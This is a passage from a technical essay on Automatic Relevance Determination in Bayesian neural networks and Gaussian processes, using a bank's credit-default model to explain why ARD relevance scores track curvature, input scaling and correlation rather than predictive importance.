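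In the earlier example, the squared weights of the two invented attributes summed to 3.23 and 0.22. Suppose that $\sigma_*$ = 0.3 and ν = 0.5. With the weights fixed, 90% of the draws for the useful attribute's scale fall between 0.53 and 1.54, and 90% of those for the useless one fall between 0.15 and 0.44. The useful attribute's scale is larger in more than 99% of paired draws. A third attribute whose squared weights sum to 2.0 has a median scale of 0.65, against 0.82 for the useful attribute, but the useful attribute's scale is larger in only about 70% of draws. A bank that published a ranking based on single best values would put the useful attribute above the third without reporting this uncertainty. In a full run the weights also vary, which usually adds to the uncertainty.

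The hyperprior matters more when an input has few weights. The table gives a typical scale, $\sqrt{(\nu\sigma_*^2+\sum_j w_{ij}^2)/(\nu+k)}$, for a strong and a weak attribute, again with $\sigma_*$ = 0.3.

| | ν = 0.5, strong / weak | ν = 5, strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| Five weights each, sums of squares 3.23 and 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.26 |
| One weight each, 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.43 / 0.28 |

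With one weight per attribute, as in logistic regression, raising ν from 0.5 to 5 reduces the ratio between the two scales from 3.5 to 1.5. Choosing a small ν does not solve the problem, because the draws then vary widely. With ν = 0.5, the top of the 90% range is about 12 times the bottom for a single weight, compared with 3 times for five weights.

In the extreme case, the data contain no information about an input. Suppose every cardholder in the training records has the same value for some attribute, and the bank has standardised that value to zero. The attribute's weights then have no effect on the fit, so, given $\sigma_*$, the posterior for its scale is the same as the prior. Its average scale might be well above that of an attribute that the data have shown to be useless. The bank should therefore compare each posterior with its prior before interpreting the ranking.

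The loop can also be slow. When $\sigma_i$ is small, the HMC step keeps the input's weights small, and small weights make another small $\sigma_i$ likely. A useful input can stay suppressed for many rounds, although it can always recover, because the draw is never exactly zero. Wide networks make this worse because, with 1,000 hidden units, one Gibbs draw typically changes $\sigma_i$ by only about 2%. Lampinen and Vehtari report that 100 nearly independent samples may require tens of thousands of rounds. They suspect that many published studies used chains that had not yet converged. If so, some published relevance scores partly reflect where the sampler started.

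### Whether ARD improves prediction

Neal complains in *Evaluation of Learning Methods* that good empirical comparisons of learning methods are scarce, and he worked on DELVE, a collection of datasets and procedures for making them. His 1998 study used DELVE to test neural networks on problems whose inputs varied in relevance. ARD often helped, but not always. A variation on early stopping inspired by ARD also helped. Early stopping ends training before the network starts to overfit and needs no posterior, so at least part of the benefit of treating inputs differently seems to be available without Bayesian inference.

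Penny and Roberts (1999) reported less favourable results in *Bayesian neural networks for classification*. They tested MacKay's version of ARD on four synthetic and four real classification problems, and found it useful only in networks with many hidden units and on data with many irrelevant variables. This makes sense because a small network has less capacity to fit noise through a useless input. The bank's network has five hidden units, and most of its 23 attributes are plausible predictors of default, so ARD may do little for its accuracy. If so, the ranking could still be informative, but the bank could not cite better predictions as evidence for it.

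Penny and Roberts also found that using the evidence to choose between models was tenable only with at least five to ten training examples per weight. They note that cross-validation is a viable alternative with that many examples. The bank has over 200 records per weight, so this restriction wouldn't affect it.

Maximising the evidence can also make predictions worse, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2004. Cai explains that fitting many scales at once can push some to extreme values that raise the evidence but reduce accuracy on new data, especially when there are many inputs and few records. *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors* (Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari, 2013) describes one form of the problem, in which the optimal value of a scale is close to zero even though the input is relevant.

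A linear weight is removed when its estimate is within one standard error of zero, so a relevant input can easily be lost. This happens 48% of the time if the true weight is one standard error in size, and 16% of the time if it is two. The removed input then has no influence on any prediction, whereas a sampler would still give it some weight.

Qi and colleagues chose the scales by how well the model predicts each record when that record is left out. Jylänki and colleagues keep the evidence framework's speed but replace single best values with an approximate posterior over both weights and scales, built from simpler distributions. This takes much less computation than sampling. Both remedies address overfitting of the scales, but neither would help if the noise model or the network itself were wrong. Lampinen and Vehtari warn that Bayesian networks can be more sensitive to such mistakes than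 simpler methods.

### Wide networks and the ARD kernel

Neal argues that a network with only a few hidden units is seldom a reasonable model, because real relationships are seldom sums of a few tanh curves. He prefers to use many units and rely on the prior to prevent overfitting. The limit of infinitely many units is a Gaussian process, and ARD spread beyond neural networks through this connection.

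Give the network $N$ hidden units, and give each output weight a Gaussian prior with variance $\omega^2/N$. Before any training, the output for one applicant is then a bias plus a sum of $N$ independent terms, each with a variance proportional to $1/N$. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to any finite group of applicants, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. The covariance between the outputs for two applicants is

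$$\text{Cov}\big(o(x),o(x')\big) = \sigma_c^2 + \omega^2\,E\big[\Psi(a)\Psi(a')\big],$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the prior variance of the output bias, and $a$ and $a'$ are the totals that a hidden unit computes for the two applicants. The difference $a-a'$ has variance $\sum_i\sigma_i^2(x_i-x_i')^2$. If $\sigma_i$ is small, two applicants who differ only in attribute $i$ have almost the same totals, and so almost the same output.

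The formula is simplest if the hidden units compute cosines in place of tanh, with biases spread evenly over a full cycle. The expectation is then exactly $\tfrac12\exp\big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2(x_i-x_i')^2\big)$. Apart from constants, this is the ARD kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}.$$

The lengthscale $\ell_i$ is the distance along input $i$ over which the function changes appreciably. For two applicants who differ by 2 units in one attribute, the correlation between their outputs is 0.26 if σ = 0.82 and 0.99 if σ = 0.06. With tanh units, the covariance has a different formula that also depends on where the applicants are relative to zero, but $\sigma_i$ still determines how quickly the function can vary along input $i$.

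A Gaussian process removes the weights from the problem. For regression with Gaussian noise, one can compute the evidence exactly and only needs to fit the lengthscales, the overall variance $s^2$ and the noise level. Cai gives a small example with 120 observations of a function that depends only on the first of two inputs. Maximising the evidence gives lengthscales of about 1.7 and 140, so the fitted function is almost flat along the second input.

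However, each evaluation takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of records, which Cai considers prohibitive beyond a few thousand. For the bank's 30,000 cardholders the covariance matrix alone has 900 million entries, so the bank would need an approximation. Jylänki and colleagues add that optimising lengthscales carries the same risk of overfitting as optimising the scales of a finite network.

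### Horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors

With ν = 0.5 and $\sigma_*$ fixed, about a quarter of the scales generated by Neal's hyperprior are more than ten times $\sigma_*$, but practically none are less than a tenth of it. Useless inputs can therefore have very small scales only if $\sigma_*$ is itself small. Lampinen and Vehtari set the typical value of $\sigma_*$ to about 0.0001 for 23 inputs and rely on the long upper tail to allow larger scales for the useful inputs.

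The horseshoe prior extends in both directions. Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, use it to remove surplus hidden units, by grouping the weights that enter each unit. Grouping the weights that leave each input gives

$$w_{ij}\sim N(0,\tau_i^2\upsilon^2), \qquad \tau_i\sim C^+(0,1), \qquad \upsilon\sim C^+(0,b).$$

$C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which has its highest density at zero and a very long tail. The shared scale υ shrinks every input towards zero, but an individual $\tau_i$ can be large enough to cancel this shrinkage. About 6% of the $\tau_i$ are below 0.1 and another 6% are above 10. The resulting prior on a weight has infinite density at zero, so it shrinks small weights severely and barely shrinks large ones.

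Ghosh and colleagues found that when data are limited and large weights are left alone, slightly different data can produce vastly different predictions. The regularised horseshoe therefore replaces the variance $\tau_i^2\upsilon^2$ with $c^2\tau_i^2\upsilon^2/(c^2+\tau_i^2\upsilon^2)$, which barely changes small scales but caps large ones at $c$. With $c$ = 1, a scale of 0.01 stays at 0.01 and a scale of 10 becomes 0.995. This seems sensible for prediction, but it gives all the strongest inputs nearly the same scale, so $\tau_i$ is probably better for ranking them.

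The horseshoe still never sets an input's weights exactly to zero. Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué (2026) note in *Neural Feature Governance* that no continuous prior can, because it gives zero probability to any single value. A spike-and-slab prior puts some probability on zero itself by giving each input a switch $z_i$. With probability $1-\pi$ the switch is off and all five of the input's weights are zero (the spike). With probability $\pi$ it is on and the weights come from an ordinary continuous distribution (the slab). Each input then has a posterior inclusion probability, which is the posterior probability that its switch is on.

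For one linear weight, the calculation needs only the evidence under the two alternatives. Suppose the standard error is 0.1, the slab has σ = 0.5, and the switch is on or off with equal prior probability. An estimate of 0.5 then gives an inclusion probability above 99.99%, and an estimate of 0.05 gives 18%. For the second estimate, ARD by maximum evidence would give only a scale of zero. The 18% is easier to interpret than a scale, but it depends heavily on the slab. With the same data and σ = 10, it falls to about 1%.

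Computation is the other difficulty. The bank's 23 switches have 8.4 million possible settings, and HMC cannot move between them because it needs a smooth density. Cai describes a compromise for Gaussian processes, the SAAS prior, which puts half-Cauchy distributions on the inverse squared lengthscales. Its developers reported that sampling the lengthscales was essential for finding the few inputs that matter among many.

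### What is feasible for larger networks

Neal has run sampled ARD on much larger networks than the bank needs. One experiment predicted whether a molecule would produce a biological response from 1,776 features, using 3,000 training cases and a network with several hidden layers and 17,457 parameters. The model had scales for the inputs and others for six groups of inputs. The run took 10 hours on one graphics processor for 4,000 iterations of 2,500 small steps each. An image classifier with 239,370 parameters took 11 days for 500 iterations. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, speed up HMC with an approximation that is quick to compute, and they also apply it to networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters.

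Samplers that give up some exactness can handle much larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the training that precedes it, whereas it once took 10 or 100 times longer. They collect results for an 11-million-parameter image network, a 73-million-parameter one, and a language model in which the sampler handled 218 million of 8 billion parameters. Many of these methods use only part of the data at each step and omit the accept-or-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling, but their numbers undermine the common claim that it cannot scale. Dabiran, Sandhu and colleagues (2023), for instance, still called sampling potentially "prohibitively expensive" for deep networks in *Sparse Bayesian neural networks for regression*. However, Sommer and Rügamer also defend the standard Gaussian prior with a single scale, which doesn't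 rank inputs. Sampling the weights of a large network is therefore better established than sampling a separate scale for each of its inputs.

Exact zeros are now possible too, though in smaller networks. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) replaces HMC with a sampler in which every weight moves at constant speed and reverses direction at random times. When a weight reaches zero, it stays there for a random period, and the fraction of time it spends at zero estimates the probability that it is zero. On a house-price dataset, a network with 752 parameters had about two-thirds of its weights at zero in a typical draw. Its error was 2.97, against 2.86 for a standard HMC sampler, a small difference compared with the variation between test splits.

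The method is slow, though. On one split of the house-price data, the version without zeros was about 20 times less efficient per gradient than HMC on this network, and about 50 times less efficient on one with 5,852 parameters. Arnstad and colleagues also ran the sampler on images of handwritten digits, where they do not expect it to have converged. Some pixels are blank in every training image, so the data contain no information about their weights. An ordinary Gaussian prior left all of those weights nonzero, while the spike-and-slab prior left 5% nonzero. The bank's constant attribute had the same problem, which the spike-and-slab prior largely removes here.

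Most other recent work on sparse priors aims to make networks smaller. Ekwe and colleagues put switches on hidden units and, on the digit images, keep as few as 8% of the units. *SoU-RHS* (2026) applies the regularised horseshoe to the filters of image networks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares new shrinkage priors with the horseshoe, but in networks with only 16 hidden units. A network with fewer hidden units or filters takes less computation to run, but a bank would still not know which of its 23 attributes the remaining units use.

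## What a relevance score measures

Whichever prior and algorithm the bank chooses, it gets 23 scales, which rank its attributes. Mbuvha and colleagues interpret this ranking as showing relative influence. But influence could mean predictive importance, sensitivity or causal effect, and an attribute can rank high on one and low on another.

### Four quantities called influence

The relevance score of input $i$ is the inferred $\sigma_i$ or its square, and for a Gaussian process it is $1/\ell_i$. This definition does not refer to prediction errors or the output.

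Predictive importance compares two models. The bank trains one on all 23 attributes and another without attribute $i$, then measures both on new cases:

$$I_i = E\big[L(y, f_{-i}(x_{-i}))\big] - E\big[L(y, f(x))\big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss (squared error, or cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes), $f$ is the full model's prediction, and $f_{-i}$ is the prediction of the model trained without the attribute.

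Sensitivity concerns a single trained model. One changes an input, holds the others fixed and records how far the output moves. A common summary, which Cai gives for Gaussian processes, is the average squared slope

$$S_i = E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big],$$

taken over the distribution of the inputs. For an attribute with only two values, such as gender in these records, it makes more sense to compare the outputs at the two values.

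The causal effect is a property of the cardholders and doesn't depend on the bank's model. The average effect of changing the attribute from $a$ to $a'$ is $E[Y(a')]-E[Y(a)]$, where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have if someone set the attribute to $a$. Lampinen and Vehtari call sensitivity "causal importance", which can mislead, but they add that it is unrelated to causality in the system being modelled.

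These quantities can easily differ. Suppose one cardholder in a thousand has a court judgment for debt, and the entry raises the network's probability of default from 10% to 60%. The network is very sensitive to the entry, but leaving it out would barely change the average error, because 999 of every 1,000 predictions would stay about the same. If the bank charges every cardholder the same interest rate, the rate has no predictive importance in the bank's records, though doubling it might well cause defaults. Repayment status is useful for prediction, and the network responds to it, but if a clerk changed an applicant's record from two months late to paid on time, the applicant would have no more money than before and would probably be just as likely to default.

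Relevance scores, predictive importance, and sensitivity cannot establish a causal effect when computed from the bank's records alone. The remaining question is whether $\sigma_i$ can serve as a proxy for predictive importance or sensitivity.

In a linear model, the single weight $w_i$ is the slope, so $S_i = w_i^2$. If the inputs are uncorrelated, leaving out input $i$ raises the expected squared error by $w_i^2$ times that input's variance. If the inputs are also standardised, both quantities rank them in the same order. The fitted scale largely follows that order too, because maximising the evidence gives $\hat\sigma_i^2 = \hat w_i^2 - s^2$ for any input that is kept. But a bank with a linear model has little need for a relevance score, since it can read the weights directly.

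### Why the score follows curvature

With a hidden layer, the first-layer weights no longer equal the slopes. Lampinen and Vehtari differentiate the network's output $d$ times with respect to one input:

$$\frac{\partial^d o}{\partial x_i^d} = \sum_j v_j\,w_{ij}^{\,d}\,\Psi^{(d)}(a_j),$$

where $\Psi^{(d)}$ is the $d$-th derivative of the hidden units' curve. The output weight $v_j$ enters once whatever the value of $d$, while the first-layer weight enters to the power $d$. The table shows the product $v\,w^d$ for three hidden units that all have the same slope at their centre.

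| First-layer weight $w$ | Output weight $v$ | First derivative ($vw$) | Second ($vw^2$) | Third ($vw^3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A network can therefore produce any slope with a tiny first-layer weight if the output weight is large enough. The first unit in the table computes $10\tanh(0.1x)$, which equals 0.997 at $x=1$ and 1.974 at $x=2$, so over that range it is almost exactly the straight line $x$. The bank's network could compute the same function with its five hidden units, each with a first-layer weight of 0.1 and an output weight of 2. The squared first-layer weights would then add up to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the useless attribute after the first round of training in the earlier worked example.

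The prior penalises large output weights, but all the output weights share one scale, which adjusts to the size the network as a whole requires. The penalty therefore does not affect the score of an attribute whose effect depends on large output weights.

A curved effect, by contrast, is easiest to produce by enlarging the first-layer weights, and $\sigma_i$ then has to grow with them. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size, so to produce a second derivative of 1, the output weights would have to add up to about 130 if the first-layer weights were 0.1, but only 1.3 if they were 1.

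Gaussian processes behave the same way. Under the ARD kernel, the typical size of the $d$-th derivative along input $i$ is proportional to $s/\ell_i^d$, where $s$ is the overall scale that all inputs share. A long lengthscale combined with a large $s$ gives a steep, nearly straight function. As Cai puts it, the lengthscale measures the rate of variation, not the contribution to predictive accuracy.

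The attribute of most concern to the bank is gender, which has two values. Any function of a two-valued input alone can be drawn as a straight line between two points, so unless gender interacts strongly with other attributes, the network can represent even a large gender effect with small first-layer weights. A low score for gender is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

Lampinen and Vehtari consider capturing the linear effects separately by adding weights that run directly from the inputs to the output. Each input would then have two scales, and they point out that the scales of the direct weights are not comparable with those of the hidden-layer weights. The extra weights can also slow the sampler considerably.

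### Eight equally important inputs

Lampinen and Vehtari tested the argument in 2001 on a problem with a known answer. The target was a sum of eight functions, each of a different input, ranging from linear to strongly curved. Every input was uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, and they scaled the functions to have equal variance, so all eight inputs had equal predictive importance. They trained a network with 20 hidden units by MacKay's method and compared its ARD scales with the error from leaving each input out and the average sizes of the first and second derivatives.

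The inputs with linear effects had the smallest weights and received low relevance scores. Across the eight inputs, the scales were closer to the second derivatives than to the first derivatives or the leave-one-out errors. Lampinen and Vehtari urged caution in using ARD to choose inputs, remove them or rank them by importance.

This was a single demonstration, but the result has held up in repeated simulations with Gaussian processes. Piironen and Vehtari averaged over 200 simulated datasets in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) and found that almost linear inputs scored far lower than equally relevant nonlinear ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive*, used a particularly clean design. Their target was

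$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j\sin(\phi_j x_j) + \varepsilon,$$

with frequencies $\phi_j$ equally spaced from $\pi/10$ to $\pi$, amplitudes $A_j$ that gave every term a variance of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The inputs were independent, and in the first version each was uniform between −1 and 1. Over that range the first sine is almost a straight line, and the eighth completes a full cycle. They fitted a Gaussian process to 300 points by maximising the evidence, and repeated this on 200 simulated datasets.

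On average, ARD gave half of the inputs scores close to zero. Each of those inputs accounts for a variance of 1, while the noise variance is 0.09. Leaving out any one of them would therefore raise the expected squared error from 0.09 to 1.09, about twelvefold, even if the other seven functions were known exactly. One of the low-scoring effects, the fourth sine, curves enough to nearly flatten out by the ends of its range. When Paananen and colleagues added 42 inputs with no effect, ARD still scored the nonlinear inputs higher.

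A relevance score of exactly zero would mean that the input has no effect on the network's output. But ARD usually leaves small positive scores, which can belong either to useless inputs or to valuable ones whose effect is linear.

### Measuring the effect on predictions directly

Paananen and colleagues propose two replacement scores. Both start from the same fitted Gaussian process with the same lengthscales, but rank the inputs by their effect on the predictions.

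The KL method moves one input of one training case by a tiny amount Δ and compares the predictive distributions before and after. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For case $n$ and input $i$ the score is

$$r(n,i) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x^{(n)})\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x^{(n)}+\Delta_i)\big)},$$

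and the method averages it over all the training cases. With Gaussian noise and constant uncertainty, this is the size of the slope divided by the standard deviation of the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, a short calculation gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the size of the slope of $o$. In the bank's case, an applicant with a 50% probability of default would then count about 3.6 times as much as an equally steep case at 2%.

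The VAR method measures how the mean prediction varies beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each training case. For each case, it estimates which values of input $i$ are plausible given the other inputs, treating all the inputs as jointly Gaussian. It then computes the variance of the mean prediction over those values and averages this variance across the cases to give the score. The score does not account for uncertainty in the predictions, but it can distinguish a small local fluctuation from a sustained rise.

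In a second version of the sine experiment, the inputs were normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, and both methods gave all eight inputs almost equal scores. With uniform inputs, both methods also favoured the nonlinear inputs, though less strongly than ARD did.

For KL, at least, the true functions explain most of this. With uniform inputs, the average steepness of the first sine is 1.72 and that of the eighth is 2.83, even though their variances are equal. With normal inputs, the figures are 2.50 and 2.97. A measure based on slopes would therefore rank the eighth sine higher in the uniform case even if the model had learned every function perfectly. VAR's ranking may come partly from its Gaussian approximation, which places about 8% of the values outside the range of the data.

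The average squared slope $S_i$ measures sensitivity, which is different from predictive importance, so a bank should choose its measure according to which of the two it needs. With $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the function $0.1\sin(10x)$ has a root mean square slope 72% of that of the straight line $x$, but only about a seventieth of its variance. Cai recommends $S_i$ for comparing linear and nonlinear effects on the grounds that it does not confuse rapid variation with a large contribution to prediction, but this example shows that the claim is too strong.

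Even so, the replacements did better than ARD on real data. Paananen and colleagues used five public datasets with between 7 and 102 inputs, four with numerical outcomes and one with a yes-or-no outcome. They split each dataset randomly 50 times. For each split, they fitted the full model, ranked the inputs by each method, refitted smaller models with only the top-ranked inputs, and measured how well these predicted the held-out cases. On all five datasets, the models built from the KL and VAR rankings predicted better than those built from the ARD ranking. The gains were largest for models with one to four inputs, which suggests that ARD was ranking inputs with curved effects above more useful inputs with straighter effects. This is good evidence about predictive importance because the test measured prediction directly. Paananen and colleagues acknowledge that one could do better still with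 Piironen and Vehtari's projection method, which searches for a small set of inputs that keeps most of the full model's predictive performance, though this takes much more computation.

In *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Saha, Liu and Liang (2024) try to repair the score within the model. They put a spike-and-slab prior on every weight and estimate the probability that each weight belongs to the slab. To score an input, they multiply these probabilities along every path from the input to the output and average over the paths, so the later layers count too. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the correlation between these scores and the true effect sizes was between 0.90 and 0.95. But within each simulated dataset, every input entered through the same function, either linear or curved. The experiment therefore did not test whether the scores can compare a linear effect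 with a curved one, which is where ARD fails.

*Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection Using variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (2024) addresses that comparison. It models the outcome as a sum of one function per input, each made up of a linear term and several nonlinear terms uncorrelated with it. An input has no effect if all its terms vanish, and a linear effect if only the linear term remains. This distinguishes low relevance from low curvature, but the additive model cannot represent an attribute whose effect depends on another attribute, and the bank presumably chose a network partly to capture such interactions.

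The bank can measure sensitivity without changing its model. It already has the formula for $\partial o/\partial x_i$ and can quickly average the squared slope over its 30,000 cardholders and its sampled networks. Predictive importance takes longer because it requires training 23 more networks. Correlated attributes complicate both measures. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), for example, compares three importance measures and finds that they rank inputs similarly when correlations are mild but differ in reliability when correlations are strong.

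### Units and scaling

The relevance score also depends on the units of each input. Suppose the bank records payments in thousands of dollars where it used to record dollars. Every payment becomes a thousand times smaller, and weights a thousand times larger produce exactly the same network. If $\sigma_i$ also becomes a thousand times larger, the evidence is exactly the same as before. A bank that maximises the evidence would therefore get identical predictions and a relevance score a thousand times higher. (Under Neal's prior the common scale $\sigma_*$ pulls the individual scales together, so the predictions would change slightly too.)

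Analysts usually rescale the inputs first. Cai calls this step "not cosmetic", because a long lengthscale might otherwise mean only that the input's numerical values are large. The choice of rescaling also matters. Mbuvha and colleagues used min-max scaling, which subtracts an attribute's smallest value and divides by its range. Every attribute then runs from 0 to 1, but their standard deviations can still differ. The table uses the ranges and standard deviations in OpenML's *Default-of-Credit-Card-Clients-Dataset* and in *Dataset statistics* (2022), a statistical profile of the same records. The last column gives the first-layer weight an attribute needs, relative to age's weight, for a change of one standard deviation to have the same effect on the hidden units.

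| Attribute | Range | Standard deviation | After min-max scaling | Weight needed (age = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.49 | 0.489 | 0.3 |
| Age | 58 | 9.2 | 0.159 | 1 |
| Credit limit | 990,000 | 129,748 | 0.131 | 1.2 |
| Repayment status, September | 10 | 1.12 | 0.112 | 1.4 |
| Bill, September | 1,130,091 | 73,636 | 0.065 | 2.4 |
| Payment, August | 1,684,259 | 23,041 | 0.014 | 11.6 |

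The August payment is the extreme case because one cardholder paid 1,684,259 New Taiwan dollars, while the average was 5,921. Min-max scaling therefore puts nearly everyone else in a narrow band near zero. If the bank capped payments at half the largest payment before scaling, the scaled values of payments below the cap would double, and a difference between two of those payments would have the same effect with half the weight.

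Mbuvha and colleagues report variances, so the differences are squared. For the same effect per standard deviation, the August payment would score about 135 times as high as age and about 1,300 times as high as gender. The August payment has the smallest spread of all 23 attributes after scaling, and it is the only one of the six payment amounts they name among the attributes on which their two networks agreed. Scaling may well be part of the reason, but it can't fully explain their ranking, because they also name repayment status and credit limit, which min-max scaling compresses much less. They don't report a run with standardised attributes, which would have helped to show how much scaling affected the ranking.

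Dividing by the standard deviation is probably the better default, but the score still depends on the analyst's choices. After standardising, the largest August payment would still be 73 standard deviations above the average, while most cardholders would differ from one another by a small fraction of a standard deviation. A bank might reasonably put such an attribute on a logarithmic scale. That would also change which effects count as curved, because a function that is linear in the logarithm of a payment is sharply curved in the payment itself. Since the score depends on curvature, the transformation alone could move an attribute up or down the ranking.

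### A useful prior with a misleading name

These criticisms don't count against using ARD for prediction. Paananen and colleagues object to using the ARD kernel to assess relevance, but not to the kernel in general, and Piironen and Vehtari note that separate lengthscales often fit the data better than a single one. Lampinen and Vehtari call ARD "often a very favorable prior" because the alternative, a single shared scale, assumes that all the inputs are equally nonlinear. Few analysts would defend that assumption explicitly, and ARD relaxes it.

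This reply is convincing, and it also explains how a prior can be good for prediction while its scales rank the attributes poorly. Suppose the risk of default rises steadily with one attribute and jumps at some threshold of another. A network with one shared scale must either smooth out the jump or allow wiggles in the steady effect. ARD can give the first attribute a small scale and the second a large one. The small scale keeps the first attribute's effect close to linear, which is correct here, without suppressing it, because large output weights carry the effect to the prediction.

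The low score causes harm when someone acts on it. If the bank removes the attribute to simplify its model, the network loses a strong predictor. If the bank tells an applicant that the attribute hardly mattered, that may be false.

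## Correlated inputs, repeated runs and cut-offs

Before the bank acts on its ranking, it should know whether it would get the same ranking if it trained the network again, drew a slightly different sample of cardholders, or added another attribute. The main obstacle to a stable ranking is attributes that carry the same information. The extreme case, two identical attributes, has an exact solution.

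### Two identical attributes

Suppose the records contain the same attribute twice under different names, so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every cardholder. Hidden unit $j$ then receives

$$w_{1j}x_1 + w_{2j}x_2 = (w_{1j}+w_{2j})\,x_1 .$$

The likelihood depends on the two weights only through their sum, $u_j$. Under the prior, the weights are independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, so $u_j$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the weights, so it depends on $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ only through $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. This holds exactly, for any number of hidden units and any kind of outcome. Similarly, the evidence for a Gaussian process with the ARD kernel depends on the two length scales only through $1/\ell_1^2+1/\ell_2^2$.

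If the evidence is highest when the two variances add up to 0.66, the scales (0.81, 0), (0.57, 0.57) and (0, 0.81) are equally good and give identical predictions. The first attribute might rank near the top with the first pair of scales and at the bottom with the last. More records would not help, because the two columns would still be identical.

The split that the bank sees therefore depends on the algorithm. With MacKay's updates, training divides each $u_j$ in proportion to the prior variances, so the first copy gets a share $r = \sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$. Its sum of squared weights is $r^2\sum_j u_j^2$. Its number of well-determined weights works out as $r\gamma$, where γ is the number for a single attribute with the combined variance. The update then gives

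$$\sigma_1^2 \leftarrow \frac{r^2\sum_j u_j^2}{r\gamma} = r\,\frac{\sum_j u_j^2}{\gamma}, \qquad \sigma_2^2 \leftarrow (1-r)\,\frac{\sum_j u_j^2}{\gamma}.$$

The updates adjust the total but never change the ratio between the two scales. If the bank starts the scales at 1 and 0.5, they finish at 0.72 and 0.36, and swapping the starting values reverses the ranking. If both start at the same value, both finish at 0.57, so an attribute's score falls by 30% just because the bank recorded it twice.

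Updating one scale at a time in a linear model gives a different answer again, with the first copy updated taking the whole variance and the other getting zero. In principle, sampling treats the copies alike because their posteriors are the same. But with a small ν, Neal's hyperprior favours uneven splits, so one copy may have the larger variance throughout a short run. Leaving out either copy doesn't make the predictions worse, so both score zero for predictive importance, even if leaving out both would ruin the predictions.

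### Six bills and a proxy for gender

Real attributes are rarely identical, but the six monthly bills may come close, since a cardholder who carries a balance has similar bills month after month. For two standardised attributes with correlation ρ, write

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2 = (w_1+w_2)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + (w_1-w_2)\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

The average of the two attributes has variance $(1+\rho)/2$, and half their difference has variance $(1-\rho)/2$. If ρ = 0.95, these are 0.975 and 0.025. In a linear model, the standard error of $w_1-w_2$ is then about six times that of $w_1+w_2$. The bank's 30,000 records would contain only as much information about $w_1-w_2$ as 1,500 records would if the two bills were uncorrelated. Enough data will separate near-duplicates, but it takes far more than you would expect from the model's overall accuracy.

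Six copies make the dilution worse. If the bills were identical and started with equal scales, each would finish with a scale of 0.33, whereas a single bill would have 0.81. Age, with a scale of 0.5, would rank above all six, although the billing history as a whole matters more by the same measure. The bank could add up the six variances and report one score for billing history. This recovers exactly 0.81 if the bills are identical. It could also give all 30 weights from the bills a single scale. Either way, it loses the ranking of individual months, which the data barely determine.

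The consequences are more serious for a protected attribute, one on which a lender may not discriminate. Suppose the bank adds a summary of each person's purchases that predicts gender almost perfectly. The network can use the summary to produce nearly all of any gender effect, leaving gender itself with a scale close to zero. Gender could then have a low score even if predictions differed greatly between men and women with otherwise similar records. Deleting the gender column would change little. Comparing the network's predictions for the two groups is a better check, because it doesn't depend on how the network splits the effect between the two attributes.

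### Restarts and resampling

Different starting points can also lead to different local maxima of the evidence. Cai recommends several random restarts, keeping the solution with the highest evidence and treating a wide spread of evidence across restarts as a warning. This is sensible, but it misses cases where the evidence is flat. With two identical attributes, for example, every restart could reach the same evidence with a different ranking. Cai describes the same problem in practice, where two runs with nearly identical evidence and predictions can have visibly different lengthscales.

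The bank should therefore compare both the evidence and the scales across restarts, and it should start the scales at random, unequal values. If every run starts with equal scales, MacKay's updates will divide the variance equally between identical attributes each time, and the ranking will look stable even though it is arbitrary.

Another approach is to assess whole sets of inputs. Sykacek's *On Input Selection with Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling* used a sampler that adds, removes and swaps inputs, so that the share of time it spends on a set estimates that set's posterior probability. On a radar dataset with 33 inputs and 175 training records, the sampler used 4.3 inputs on average and visited about 500 different sets in 10,000 draws. The most probable set had a probability of only 9.1%, and the second most probable, at 8.6%, shared no inputs with it. A ranking of single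 inputs would hide these many competing explanations. The classifier was not a neural network, but its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a network with ARD on the same data.

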